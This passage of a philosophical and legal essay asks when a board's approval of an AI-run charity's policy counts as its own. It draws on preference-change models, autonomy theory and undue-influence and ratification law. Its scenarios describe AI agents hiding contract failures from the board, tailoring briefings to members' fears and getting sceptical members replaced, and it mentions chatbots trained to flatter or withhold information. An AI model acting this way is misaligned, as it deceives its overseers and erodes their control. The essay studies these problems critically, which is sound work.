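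An examiner could come closer by recording each member's views and reasons before the AI agents start writing briefings, as the writing-assistant team did weeks before their second experiment. The vote in month 0 is a crude version of such a record. She could also give the complete contract files to a dozen people with similar experience and ask how they would vote. If most of them kept the signature rule, she would have reason to suspect the briefings, though any one member might have dropped the rule anyway. Both methods require someone to plan ahead and keep a record of what the agents sent to whom. An examiner who arrives only in month 18 can still find out what the members read, but may have no way to find out what they would otherwise have thought.

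## Which influences count as distortion, and against what baseline

Suppose an examiner recorded each board member's views in month 0 and finds in month 18 that they have changed. Every preference has outside causes, so she still has to decide whether this change is a distortion, and Dworkin left no general test for that. AI researchers have a practical reason to look for a general test, because developers train AI systems to satisfy people's preferences, and the easiest way to satisfy a preference is sometimes to change it.

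### When the system can change the score

Researchers usually describe this kind of training with a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system takes an action, its situation changes with certain probabilities, and a reward function scores the step. Training looks for the policy, or rule for choosing an action in each situation, with the highest expected total score. The reward function represents what people want and stays the same throughout.

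Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let a person's reward function change. They add her *cognitive state* to the formal model. This state covers everything that affects how she would score a step, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's action can alter the cognitive state as well as the situation. She may therefore score the same event differently before and after the system influences her.

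Here s is the situation, a is the action and θ (theta) is the cognitive state. The probability of moving from one step to the next is T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), and the score for the step is R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ). The θ in the score has no time subscript because someone has to choose which cognitive state to use. It could be the person's state at that step, at the start, at the end, or in some other course of events.

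In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now scores each exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once converted, he would score each exposure at 100. He now wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but after converting he would want it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

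The cognitive state θ mixes beliefs with values. A trustee who has come to think that contracts rarely fail and one who has stopped caring whether they fail would both have a new θ. Carroll and colleagues accept this because current methods for learning what people want cannot reliably separate beliefs from values, but the distinction mattered for the charity. The selective briefings in version B mostly changed what members believed, while the tailored ones in version C may have changed what they cared about.

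### Eight ways to choose whose score counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. The *real-time* standard scores each step by the person's values at that step. In their example, exposing Bob to conspiracy theories three times scores −100, then 100, then 100, for a total of 100, while leaving him alone for three steps scores 30. A system trained on this standard would therefore convert him. They also prove that, when there are two possible reward functions and the influence cannot be undone, the real-time standard favours the influence if the person's average score afterwards would be higher than the best average available without it and the system plans far enough ahead. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time come close to using this standard.

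A system that follows a *myopic* standard looks only one step ahead. It would leave the present Bob alone, since −100 is worse than 10, but would keep feeding conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believed them. It would also favour clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. Judging by the person's *final* values gives the system the most freedom to influence her, since her earlier objections are ignored. Carroll and colleagues compare this to a common way of training chatbots, in which people judge an answer after reading it, so the chatbot can gain by flattering them or hiding information.

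The *initial* standard uses the values the person started with. It can still give an AI reason to influence her, and that influence can lock in those values or push her away from them. A therapy chatbot trained on what Charlie wants today would encourage the unhealthy habits of thought he now endorses, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate it if he did. The initial standard still favours making him a poet and keeping him one, because that was his ambition at the start.

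Under a *privileged* standard, someone picks the set of values that is correct for the setting. This can work well if they choose well, but a procedural test was supposed to avoid that judgment.

The remaining standards depend on what would have happened without the system. The *natural shifts* standard scores each step by the values the person would have had at that time if the system had done nothing. This allows for ordinary growth, but the person can't benefit from better values that the system helped her reach. Derek still becomes a poet under this standard, because he would have kept his ambition without help. The *constrained* standard uses real-time scores but requires the person's values to develop exactly as they would have without the system. It rules out manipulation, but also teaching and therapy.

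The researchers propose *ParetoUD*, which allows influence only if no version of the person that could result would regret it. Let π be the system's policy, π₀ a policy of doing nothing, and EU(π; θ) the expected total score of π judged by the values θ. π must satisfy EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(π₀; θ) for every θ the person could reach, and no other permitted policy may improve on it. Doing nothing always satisfies the inequality, and in the cases of Bob and Derek it is the only policy that does.

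Carroll and colleagues' explanation for these failures is more important than any single failure. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has exercised she will be glad of it and will want more, even for times when she is tired. The numbers are the same as Bob's. Yet many people would side with the earlier Bob and the later Diana, while a formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. If those reactions are right, the cases differ in something the numbers leave out, such as how the influence works. Philosophers who write about covert influence and bypassed judgment are trying to describe that difference.

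### One trustee, three sets of values

The numbers can still show how much depends on the choice of standard. Suppose that before the briefings, one board member assigns a value of 10 to keeping the signature rule and 4 to dropping it. Without the briefings, ordinary experience would have changed these values to 8 and 5 by month 18. With the briefings, the values at month 18 are 3 and 8.

| Values used | Keeping the rule | Dropping the rule | Ranked first |
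|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: before the briefings | 10 | 4 | Keep |
| No briefings: month 18 as it would have been | 8 | 5 | Keep |
| Final: month 18 as it is | 3 | 8 | Drop |

The rule should stay by the initial and no-briefing standards but be dropped by the final standard. The member ranks a different option first at month 18 than at month 0, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

The table would look the same whether the briefings were complete and accurate, as in version A, or tailored, as in version C. An examiner who used the initial or no-briefing standard would overrule a member for having learned from accurate briefings, while one who used the final standard would accept the result of manipulation if the briefings were tailored. To use any row as her test, she therefore needs information about the briefings that the table doesn't contain.

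ParetoUD would protect the rule, because dropping it scores 4 by the member's initial values, against 10 for keeping it. But this result depends on the rule staying in force if the AI agents do nothing. If the rule instead expired in month 18 unless the agents put its renewal on the agenda, renewal would score 3 by the member's final values, against 8 for letting the rule lapse, and only the lapse would pass. Under this standard, each possible self can veto a departure from the default outcome, which itself needs nobody's consent.

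The same figures can show whether a system would gain from sending the briefings, if they are read as the member's monthly scores with and without the rule. After the vote, the influenced member scores 8 a month without the rule, the same as she would have scored with it if the agents had never briefed her. The briefings therefore gain nothing after the vote, and they lower her score before it, while the rule is still in force and she likes it less and less. But if slightly more effective briefings had raised her score without the rule to 9, the real-time standard would favour sending them, provided the system planned enough months ahead. This also assumes that an 8 means the same amount for the earlier member as for the later one, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can compare a person's selves in that way.

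### Autonomy for a person whose values change

In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) points out that philosophers have written a lot about rational choice for people whose values change but little about their autonomy. He sets out four problems and offers no solutions.

The *fractured self* problem in the table arises because a test that counts a preference as autonomous if the person would endorse it on reflection must also specify when she must endorse it. If the test uses her view at the time she has the preference, an addict may pass. If it uses her view at an earlier time, many ordinary changes in preference fail. For example, someone who is content without children may know that if he adopted a child, he would come to love the child and want a different life. He does not endorse those later preferences now, yet few people would call a devoted parent's love alien. Using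 second-order preferences instead doesn't help much, because they often change along with the first-order ones.

The problem of the *unit of autonomy* is whether autonomy belongs to a whole person or to each of her successive selves, which might last for years. The *binding* problem follows from it. Suppose someone who expects to be tempted by social media installs an app that cuts her off after five minutes. She has governed herself well if autonomy belongs to the whole person, but if it belongs to each self, the earlier self has taken away the later one's choice. The charity's board could have bound itself similarly in month 0 by resolving that nobody could drop the signature rule for three years. That would have protected the members of month 0 from the briefings, but it would also have stopped the members in version A from acting on what they learned.

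The last problem, *paternalism*, concerns a test that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges. A nudge respects autonomy if people are happy with it, and with the decision it led to, after learning how it worked. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man into adopting a child. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad the government did it, even after it reveals its methods. The nudge passes the test, though it seems plainly incompatible with his autonomy. The man would probably pass Christman's later test too.

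For rational choice, Pettigrew favours treating a person as a group of selves and taking a weighted average of their values. With equal weights for the first and last rows of the table, keeping the rule scores 6.5 and dropping it scores 6. Dropping it scores higher once the later self has more than 6/11 of the weight, or about 55 percent. Averaging is a sensible compromise when both selves' values deserve weight, but it lets a manipulator change the result by making the later self's values more intense. If the briefings had raised the value of dropping the rule from 8 to 10, dropping it would have scored higher even at equal weights, 7 to 6.5. One could give an influenced self less weight, but only after deciding which influences count as distortion.

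### Constraints instead of a single standard

As far as the papers here show, no later work has produced a choice of θ that escapes these objections. *Constructive Alignment* builds on Carroll and colleagues' model, but represents beliefs separately from preferences, and what the AI system does separately from how designers have set up the interaction. It also gives up on finding a single correct score. The system pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five limits on how it may change her.

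The constraint closest to the philosophers' tests is *reflective endorsement*. Let τ (tau) be everything that happened between the system and the person, and θₙ her preferences at the end. The constraint is D(τ; θₙ) ≤ ε, where D measures how dissatisfied she would be looking back, and ε is how much dissatisfaction the designers allow. D is high if she would prefer some readily available change to what happened. In the table, the member's final values are 3 and 8. Looking back, she would not want the board to have kept the rule, so on that point D is zero. The briefings pass because they changed the values by which she judges them, which is the weakness Weimer found in Christman's later test. The paper mentions that one could require endorsement over a period instead of at the end. A period that went back to month 0 would include the time when she wanted to keep the rule, and the examiner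 would again have to decide between her earlier and later preferences.

*Inner coherence* requires limited conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values. Someone influenced by tailored briefings could easily meet this requirement, and could also pass Frankfurt's test.

*Epistemic integrity* is more useful for version B. It requires that the factual errors affecting a person's preferences should not be expected to grow. If a member first thought that a few contracts would fail and the selective briefings convinced her that none had, her error may have grown, and an examiner can see this without judging her values. But the constraint compares her errors only with her earlier ones. Suppose that three of 400 contracts failed, or 0.75 percent, and she first expected 5 percent to fail. Briefings that convinced her that none had failed would reduce her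 error from 4.25 points to 0.75. They would satisfy the constraint while hiding the three cases she most needed to see.

*Empowerment under uncertainty* requires the system to preserve a person's options when it is unsure what she wants. That would give the AI agents a reason not to push for ending the signature rule, whatever the members had come to think of it. This requirement is closer to Oshana's concern with actual control than to any procedural test.

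*Bounded influence* does the most to make up for the weakness of reflective endorsement, because it does not depend on the person's verdict. It compares her expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy, and limits the distance between them both at each moment and in total over time. In the example, the changes in the member's values add up to 11 points, 7 for keeping the rule and 4 for dropping it. Three of those would have happened without the briefings, so the briefings account for 8. The limit at each moment is meant to restrict how fast her preferences change, but as written it restricts how far they are from the baseline, so they could move the whole permitted distance in a single month.

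A limit on how far an influence may move people from a baseline will also rule out good teaching if the teaching changes them enough. The paper deliberately leaves the choice of baseline open. It suggests that a human tutor may be the right comparison for a student, and acknowledges that comparing people with how they would have been without intervention is not enough if their existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

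Two other papers look at the cause of a change rather than its size. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that when people's moral preferences shift over time, which judgments an AI system should follow depends on why they shifted. The later judgments have a better claim if people were still working out what they thought, and a weaker one if they had stopped considering all the information in front of them. In their study of conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues also had to separate distorted values from legitimately developed ones. They counted a case as distortion only if the user traced the discomfort to the AI system, for example by feeling talked into a moral position. They treated a new position as a sign of legitimate development if it fitted commitments the user had already described. This approach comes closer to what people mean by distortion than any measure of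 distance does. But in version C the agents chose material to fit what each member already cared about, so their influence could look like development.

### The baseline after years of advice

After eighteen months of briefings, the middle row of the table is at least imaginable. But suppose the AI agents have briefed the same member for fifteen years. "Without the briefings" could mean that she never had them, in which case she would have learned about contracts from other people and might have made different friends or left the board. Nobody can say what she would then think about signatures, and it is unclear why that opinion should count against the one she actually holds.

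The baseline could instead be what the member would think if the agents stopped today. But the agents have already shaped her values, so this comparison would nearly always find no distortion. An examiner who records the member's views each year and compares them only with the previous year's has the same problem, since fifteen small changes can add up to a large one. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about retraining AI systems on people's updated preferences. A person whose values the system has locked in may just repeat that she wants to stay as she is. If the member can no longer read a contract without help, stopping the briefings would also leave her worse informed, and her unaided view would be a poor guide to what she really thinks.

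The baseline could also be a different adviser, such as the charity's human staff, but they would have shaped her too. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the "do nothing" option because a recommender would probably show it by default, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. They advise more caution about influence where it is especially hard to say what doing nothing means. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) likewise holds that requirements for disclosure, reversibility and independent measures of well-being should be stronger the more power a system has over what people want. This is good advice for designers, but an examiner can't use it to determine whether a particular vote was the member's own.

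Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, thinks it is an exaggeration to say that no baseline can be neutral because every way of presenting a choice favours something. He argues that systematic framing effects are hard to find, that experience weakens some of them, and that for many choices a large class of equivalent presentations gives roughly the same results. If he is right, an examiner could write several fair briefings, with the same facts in different orders and words, and give them to comparable people. If their views came out alike, any of the briefings would do as a baseline, and none would need to be perfectly neutral. However, his argument covers only different descriptions of the same options, so it does not apply to a briefing that leaves out relevant facts, such as three failed contracts.

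### What would settle the choice

In some cases, evidence could make it unnecessary to choose a baseline. An examiner could give groups of people similar to the member either the complete contract files, a summary by human staff, or nothing, and ask everyone for values on the same scale. If every group ended up near the 8 and 5 in the middle row, the member's 3 and 8 would be out of line with every baseline. But if people who read the complete files ended up at 4 and 7, while those who read nothing stayed at 8 and 5, the briefings would have moved the member roughly to where the facts lead, and the no-briefing baseline would show what she would have thought without knowing those facts.

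In that second case, the examiner can't choose between the baselines by measuring more and needs an argument based on the purpose of the comparison. Outsiders who treat the member's approval as a sign of how well the charity has behaved need that approval to depend on the charity's record. The right baseline for them is therefore what she would think after seeing the whole record from a source with no stake in her answer. When she has relied on advice for a long time, this baseline also works better than an imagined life without advice, because the examiner can give her the record now. The argument for it is much weaker if the question is whether others may override a decision about her own life, because people are entitled to convictions that the full record would not have given them.

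The board could also choose its own baseline in month 0, before the agents have sent anything, by naming the source outsiders may later check its votes against. This raises the binding problem again, since by month 18 a member may no longer respect that source. But she could still vote as she liked, and her earlier choice would have taken away only her say in how outsiders check her vote.

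## What courts do with approvals obtained by influence

To use a baseline, an examiner has to estimate what a person would have thought without the influence. English judges can sometimes skip that step. According to *Undue Influence* (2002), a note in a Singapore law journal, the English Court of Appeal does not require someone who claims improper influence to prove that she would otherwise have refused the deal. For more than two hundred years, courts have decided which approvals count without a theory of which desires are a person's own.

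### Approving what an agent has already done

Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has *actual authority* when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants her to act as she does. If she acts without authority, the principal can still *ratify* the act by approving it afterwards, which gives it the same effect as if he had authorized it from the start.

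The relief charity's vote in month 18 was not a ratification, because it concerned future contracts. If the AI agents had committed the charity to a $2 million contract in month 17, while the signature rule was still in force, without any human signing it, and the board had approved the contract a month later, that approval would have resembled a ratification. This is only an analogy, since an agent in law is a person.

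Under section 4.06 of the Institute's Restatement, a ratification does not bind a principal who was unaware that she was missing material facts. A principal who knows she is missing facts and approves anyway takes the risk. The test in the Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, is whether the principal made a "conscious and affirmative decision" with complete knowledge of all relevant events. Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, the California equivalent, quotes a 1959 case that requires this knowledge whether the principal approves in words or only by conduct.

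The person who relies on a ratification must prove it, according to *What Amounts To Ratification*, a section of an old American treatise on contracts. In one of its examples, a corporation's secretary agreed without authority to pay a commission for finding a buyer for some of its property. The president later joined in asking a court to approve a sale to the buyer, but the corporation had not ratified the agreement because he did not know about the commission.

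This rule is closest to Christman's later test, because both make the approval depend on the person's response to an adequate account of the facts. But Christman's test requires her to learn how she came to want something, while the legal rule requires her to learn what the agent did. Under the legal rule, a board member in version C, whose briefings the AI agents had tailored to her fears, could ratify the $2 million contract without knowing about the tailoring, as long as she knew everything about the contract.

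The rule works better in version B, where the briefings left out three failed contracts. Dworkin gave no way to tell which missing facts matter. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* describes a related rule, under which a principal's consent excuses an agent's disloyal act only if the agent disclosed every fact that it knew, or should have known, would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. Three failures out of 400 contracts might not affect a reasonable board's view of the charity's suppliers, but they would probably affect its view of human signatures. The members knew they had not read every contract, so the charity could argue that they took the risk. They could answer that they had agreed to rely on summaries, but not on summaries that left out failures.

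The philosopher James Stacey Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a person's decision less autonomous. Even if he is right, the law can keep its rule, because when the principal didn't know the facts, it is fair for whoever did know them to bear the loss.

### Trust and a deal that needs explaining

In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, decided eight appeals together. In seven, a wife had used her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company. When the bank tried to take the house, she said her husband had improperly influenced her to sign. In the eighth, a wife was suing her solicitor.

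Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the judges supported, said that a court must ask how the intention to enter the transaction was produced, wording that dates from an 1807 case. If the means were unacceptable, the law will not let the transaction stand. He described two forms of unacceptable conduct. One is open pressure, such as unlawful threats. The other is taking unfair advantage of influence gained over someone, often by putting one's own interests ahead of hers when she has trusted one with her affairs. Lord Nicholls thought it impossible to define undue influence more precisely.

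Dworkin was in the same position with procedural independence. Judges can manage because they have a rule about evidence. A claimant normally has to prove undue influence, but she can do so indirectly by showing that she trusted the other party to manage her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party must then produce evidence that he behaved properly. If he doesn't, the court may infer undue influence. In a case from 1881, an impoverished father had persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their inheritance for his debts. The judge found no direct evidence of pressure, but the circumstances were suspicious enough to require an answer from the father. He never came to court, and the children won.

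In some relationships, including solicitor and client, doctor and patient, and trustee and beneficiary, the law conclusively presumes that one party has influence over the other, but not that they have abused it. Marriage is not one of these relationships, because wives often have ordinary reasons to help their husbands financially.

English law also has an answer to the dispute between procedural and substantive tests. What a person approved affects how closely a court examines her approval, but does not decide whether the approval was her own. A transaction can be the product of undue influence even if it did the claimant no harm, so a bad bargain is not part of the wrong. But a bad bargain is evidence, and the worse it is for the vulnerable person, the stronger the explanation must be. A child's birthday present to a parent needs no explanation, while a gift of nearly everything the giver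 owns does.

Lionel Smith's *First thoughts on RBS v Etridge* (2001), an email written five days after the judgment, replies to a correspondent who saw this formulation as circular. If a deal calls for explanation only when the claimant would not have entered it without undue influence, she has to prove the influence in order to presume it. Lord Nicholls can avoid this circularity by asking whether the ordinary motives of ordinary people would account for the deal, but the answer then depends on the judge's idea of an ordinary motive.

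In version C, the board members clearly trusted the AI agents to manage the charity's affairs. It is less clear whether their vote calls for explanation, since getting aid to people faster is an ordinary reason to drop a signature rule. A vote to let the agents choose their own auditor would need much more explaining.

Outside advice would not settle whether the wife acted freely either. Lord Nicholls pointed out that someone may understand exactly what she is doing and still act under another's influence. According to Estates Gazette's summary of the decision, a solicitor advising the wife has to try to make sure that she understands the transaction, but normally need not satisfy himself that nobody has unduly influenced her. Lord Bingham accepted that the safeguards for lenders would almost eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife, but would only reduce the risk that he had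 coerced her. Banks can therefore sometimes enforce an approval that was not freely given. The court allowed this because people could not borrow against their homes if lenders had to be certain that every approval was free.

### A vote that protects a deal from review

The third doctrine comes from a lawsuit over the sale of KKR Financial Holdings. The company resembled an AI-run organization in that another party managed it from day to day. The manager was an affiliate of the investment firm KKR, and the company could end the contract only by paying a fee. In December 2013 KKR agreed to buy the company by exchanging 0.51 of its own shares for each of the company's, which was 35 percent above the market price. According to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's summary, *Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings LLC* (2015), the deal needed approval from a majority of the shares not held by KKR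 and its affiliates. It got that approval in April 2014, but some stockholders sued anyway.

In *Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings LLC* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a stockholder suit over a merger. It held that if a fully informed and uncoerced majority of disinterested stockholders approves a merger with a buyer who does not control the company, courts apply the *business judgment rule*. Under this rule, judges presume that the directors acted properly, so challengers can win only by showing something as extreme as waste. The court reasoned that judges are poorly placed to assess business decisions, while informed stockholders have their own money at stake.

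The decision sets two main limits. The vote does not have this effect if the company failed to disclose troubling facts about the directors that would have mattered to voters, or if the buyer was a controlling stockholder. Later Delaware cases enforced these limits. In *Appel v. Berkman* (2018), the Supreme Court revived a suit because stockholders had been told that the chairman abstained on a sale but not that he thought it was the wrong time to sell. In the Saba Software case (2017), a lower court refused to credit a vote by stockholders whose alternative to the merger was to keep shares they could hardly trade.

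*Corwin* is the nearest legal counterpart to Quante's default-and-challenge model, because the approval stands until someone identifies a specific defect. But the reason for deferring to stockholders does not apply to the charity's board, because its members vote on other people's money.

The court's view of control is more worrying for AI-run organizations. The plaintiffs argued that the company depended so heavily on KKR's affiliate that KKR controlled it. The trial judge assumed that this dependence made the company unattractive to any other buyer, but found no control, because KKR owned less than 1 percent of the stock and could neither appoint directors nor veto the board's decisions. Stockholders had also known about the contract when they bought their shares. AI agents that write a board's briefings and run its daily operations would have the kind of influence that the judge did not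 treat as control, and the board might have become dependent on them only after its members joined.

The requirement that voters be disinterested is the only part of the three doctrines that bears directly on version D, where two sceptics left the board and candidates suggested by the AI agents replaced them. An examiner could leave out the newcomers' votes, much as the merger vote left out KKR's shares, which would leave a vote of 3 to 0 to drop the rule. But that count would still lack the sceptics' votes. If they had stayed and voted as before, the result would have been 3 to 2. The board would still have dropped the rule, but outsiders would have learned that it was divided.

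### Information, pressure and relationships

In all three areas, judges ask what the person knew, what pressure she was under and what relationship she had with whoever sought her approval, not whether she identified with her desire. The rule on undue influence protects a wife who signed wholeheartedly because she trusted her husband, so her lack of inner conflict doesn't help the bank.

Judges also assign the burden of proof partly by who is likely to have the evidence. Under Quante's model, the agents' silence protects the board's vote in version B. If the charity had to show that the members knew the material facts, that silence would count against the charity.

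But this burden helps only if someone can check the evidence. AI agents could easily produce thousands of pages showing that they had briefed the board properly, and in version B every page might be accurate. The examiner would still have to compare the briefings with the contract files.

### Enoch's argument about consent

Legal rules determine when other people may rely on an approval, but they don't explain why consent that seems sincere should ever lack moral force. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, tries to explain this while keeping the liberal idea that consent matters. On his view, consent matters because it is good for people to shape their own lives. He distinguishes two values within autonomy. A person has *sovereignty* over a matter if she has the last word on it, and *nonalienation* if her own deep commitments determine it. Enoch's nonalienation is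 more objective than Christman's because it does not depend on whether the person feels alienated.

Enoch's main example is a woman in a patriarchal society who goes hungry so that the men in her family can eat more than they need. She endorses this preference at every level, without inner conflict. Under Frankfurt's and Christman's tests, the preference would be her own, but Enoch thinks the absence of conflict may only show how deep the oppression goes.

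Enoch concludes that the fault lies in the history of the woman's preference, not its content. In a society without such expectations, a woman might make the same sacrifice out of love, and the preference could be fully her own. If someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preferences with good ones, the new preferences would not be autonomous. Enoch doubts that anyone can describe the harmful histories in morally neutral terms, since even coercion and manipulation seem to be partly moral ideas.

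Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice to the person shaped it in the appropriate way, though he admits that he cannot fully define "appropriate". If a kidnapper happens to keep his victim in a room with a piano and the victim comes to love playing, the injustice helped cause that love but doesn't make it any less the victim's own. When an injustice does make a preference less autonomous, how much less depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played.

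Consent that rests on such a preference lacks its usual force. Suppose someone lies to a music lover about her prospects, so that she comes to prefer philosophy and gives away her instruments. Taking them may wrong her, even if the taker is not the one who lied. Enoch adds that this is not in itself a reason to interfere with her, because her sovereignty is still at stake and outsiders are often unsure what shaped a preference. She may also make the preference her own later, perhaps by endorsing it after she understands how it arose.

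On this account, the result for the charity depends on what the AI agents owed the board. Members are entitled to honest reports from whoever manages the charity for them, so the agents would wrong them by deliberately hiding failures. If the agents had chosen which contracts to include in the briefings by size, and so left out the failures by accident, there might be no injustice, although the members would have been just as misinformed.

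In *How nudging upsets autonomy*, Enoch uses the same two values to explain what is wrong with nudges. A nudged person may keep the last word and get a result that fits her deep commitments, but she does not get that result *because* she had the last word. This fits the best case in version C. A member whose fears the agents exploited might have voted for something she really values, but her vote would not be what connected her values to the outcome.

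### Replies to Enoch

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, gives the example of a gay man in a homophobic society who has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He can't end the persecution by himself, so he grudgingly joins an activist group, and over the years he comes to value collective action for its own sake. Oppression caused the change directly, but Pettigrew hesitates to call his choices nonautonomous. Enoch could answer that the man has made the preference his own. That may be true, but then the way he came to value collective action would matter more than the injustice that started the change.

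Pettigrew also objects that Enoch's account may be circular. A system might give people exactly the preferences it goes on to satisfy. Whether that system is unjust depends partly on whether satisfying those preferences counts in its favour, and that depends on whether they are autonomous. But on Enoch's account, whether they are autonomous depends on whether the system is unjust. Pettigrew thinks there may be no fact of the matter in such a case.

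This objection is serious for an AI-run organization that teaches its principals to value speed and then gives them speed. It has less force in version B, because the duty to report honestly doesn't depend on what the board has come to want. Before deciding anything about the members' preferences, an examiner can find that the agents broke this duty.

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Pettigrew suggests looking at how injustice produces a preference. He imagines Holt, who has never wanted children but has one because of social penalties and pressure from a partner. Caring for the child changes how Holt sees being a parent, and Holt later agrees to have another. Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective because Holt's new preferences came from close attention to being a parent. He contrasts Holt with a patient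 who agrees to risky surgery because everything in her society has taught her that an unproductive life is worthless. She had some freedom to make up her own mind but lacked the resources to use it, such as other ways of thinking.

Pettigrew distinguishes version A, where members read about good and bad contracts and drew their own conclusions, from versions B and C, where the AI agents limited the material members could reason from. This distinction leaves open how much room for agency is enough. But Pettigrew allows consent to be partly effective, so that acting on it may be wrong but less wrong than acting without any consent. An examiner would therefore not always need an exact threshold.

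### Void, open to withdrawal, or no longer evidence

An approval that fails one of these tests might be void, be open to withdrawal, or only stop being evidence that things went well.

A void approval never had any effect, and the principal can't make it valid later, even if she likes the result. Courts are reluctant to treat approvals as void. In *Composecure, L.L.C. v. Cardux, LLC* (2018), a company had made a sales agreement without complying with its own rule on dealings with related parties. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that this breach made the agreement voidable, not void, so the parties' later conduct could ratify it. Treating the charity's vote as void would mean that the agents had no authority for any contract they signed under the new policy. It would also prevent members who had learned everything from standing by their vote, which invites the objection about paternalism.

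An approval that can be withdrawn stays in force unless the principal withdraws it. Section 2314 of California's Civil Code lets a principal rescind a ratification made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts. Page says in *Necessity Of Full Knowledge Of Facts* that she can then escape both the ratification and the original contract, at least against people who have not relied on the ratification in good faith. This suits version B, because members who learn about the failures can decide for themselves. It does little for a member if the briefings have changed her values so much that she no longer wants to withdraw, and it comes too late for contracts that honest suppliers have already acted on.

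Enoch's later work suggests that a principal may also have a complaint that withdrawal does not address. Enoch (2024) argues in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* that people consent to one thing *rather than* another. Someone who hires a bodyguard because of a threat may validly consent to paying rather than going unprotected, though he never consented to the threat. Similarly, if the AI agents had set a pace at which human signatures always delayed aid, the board might sincerely prefer dropping the rule to late deliveries, but that preference would not be an endorsement of the pace.

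Disregarding an approval as evidence does not change anyone's rights. Courts do roughly this when a stockholder vote fails the conditions in *Corwin*. The merger stays closed, but the vote no longer protects the directors, and the court examines their conduct more closely. It may still find that they did nothing wrong. A donor could treat the charity's vote the same way, leaving the new policy in place but judging the charity by its deliveries and accounts instead of the board's approval. She would need less proof for this than a court needs to set a contract aside, because if she were wrong, the members would lose only her confidence in their vote.

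## Whether the tests can certify or disqualify endorsement of an AI-run organization

A donor deciding how much weight to give the charity board's vote would want to know how the members do on each procedural test. The table lists the results so far, with Colburn's disclosure question filling the gap in Dworkin's test.

| Test | A: complete briefings | B: three failures left out | C: tailored briefings | D: two members replaced |
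|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Pass | Pass | Fail only for members who reject the motive they acted on | Pass |
| Dworkin, with Colburn's question | Pass | Fail if the omission changed the vote | Pioneer fails, anxious member unclear | Pass |
| Christman (2009) | Pass for most members | Mostly pass | Anxious member may fail, pioneer unclear | Pass |
| Mele | Pass | Pass | Probably pass | Pass |

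Passing Mele's or Colburn's condition means only that an examiner has found no defect. Knutzen's standard and the law of ratification would also count against version B.

### Research on the people who direct AI systems

No published study appears to have applied any of the four tests to the principals of an AI-run organization. The nearest work from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns individual users of AI assistants.

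Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Situating Vulnerability*, which describes two ways in which a decision can stop being one's own when one confides in a chatbot. In *stealth influence*, the chatbot's framing and warmth make one option feel like the user's own idea. In *substitution*, she hands over one small decision after another until she no longer works out her own reasons. Either way, she may be entirely satisfied. Xu and colleagues conclude that "surface consent" is not evidence of autonomy and that one has to look at how the decision formed. They would ask whether the user had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own and whether she could have disagreed. Asking about her reasons only restates the problem that the four philosophers set out to solve. Asking about disagreement is more useful because it reveals that the two members who disagreed in version D are no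 longer on the board, which all four tests miss.

*The Intercepted Self* (2025) applies Frankfurt's idea of identification to assistants that plan their actions using data about people's past behaviour. It suggests that such assistants may get steadily better at reducing their users' uncertainty, which would also make those users look more wholehearted. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes people who helped personalize an AI agent to represent their preferences. They endorsed the agent's views as their own even when it expressed them in clearly different terms. The agent appeared to represent their interests, but its training data and its developers' decisions also guided it in important ways. The charity's members might be just as trusting if they had helped set up the agents that brief them.

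Researchers who study organizations tend to ask who is in control instead of whether people's preferences are their own. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. An AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) similarly holds that having the final choice about whether to use what an AI system has made does not by itself give someone control over the action it carries out. Like Oshana's condition, both would let an examiner find fault with the charity without deciding anything about the members' preferences.

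### Who keeps the history

Christman's test requires an adequate description of how a member came to her view, and the AI agents hold most of the material for one. The members have their briefings, while the agents have the drafts they rejected, any reasons they recorded for choosing one passage over another, and the names of the board candidates they considered but did not suggest.

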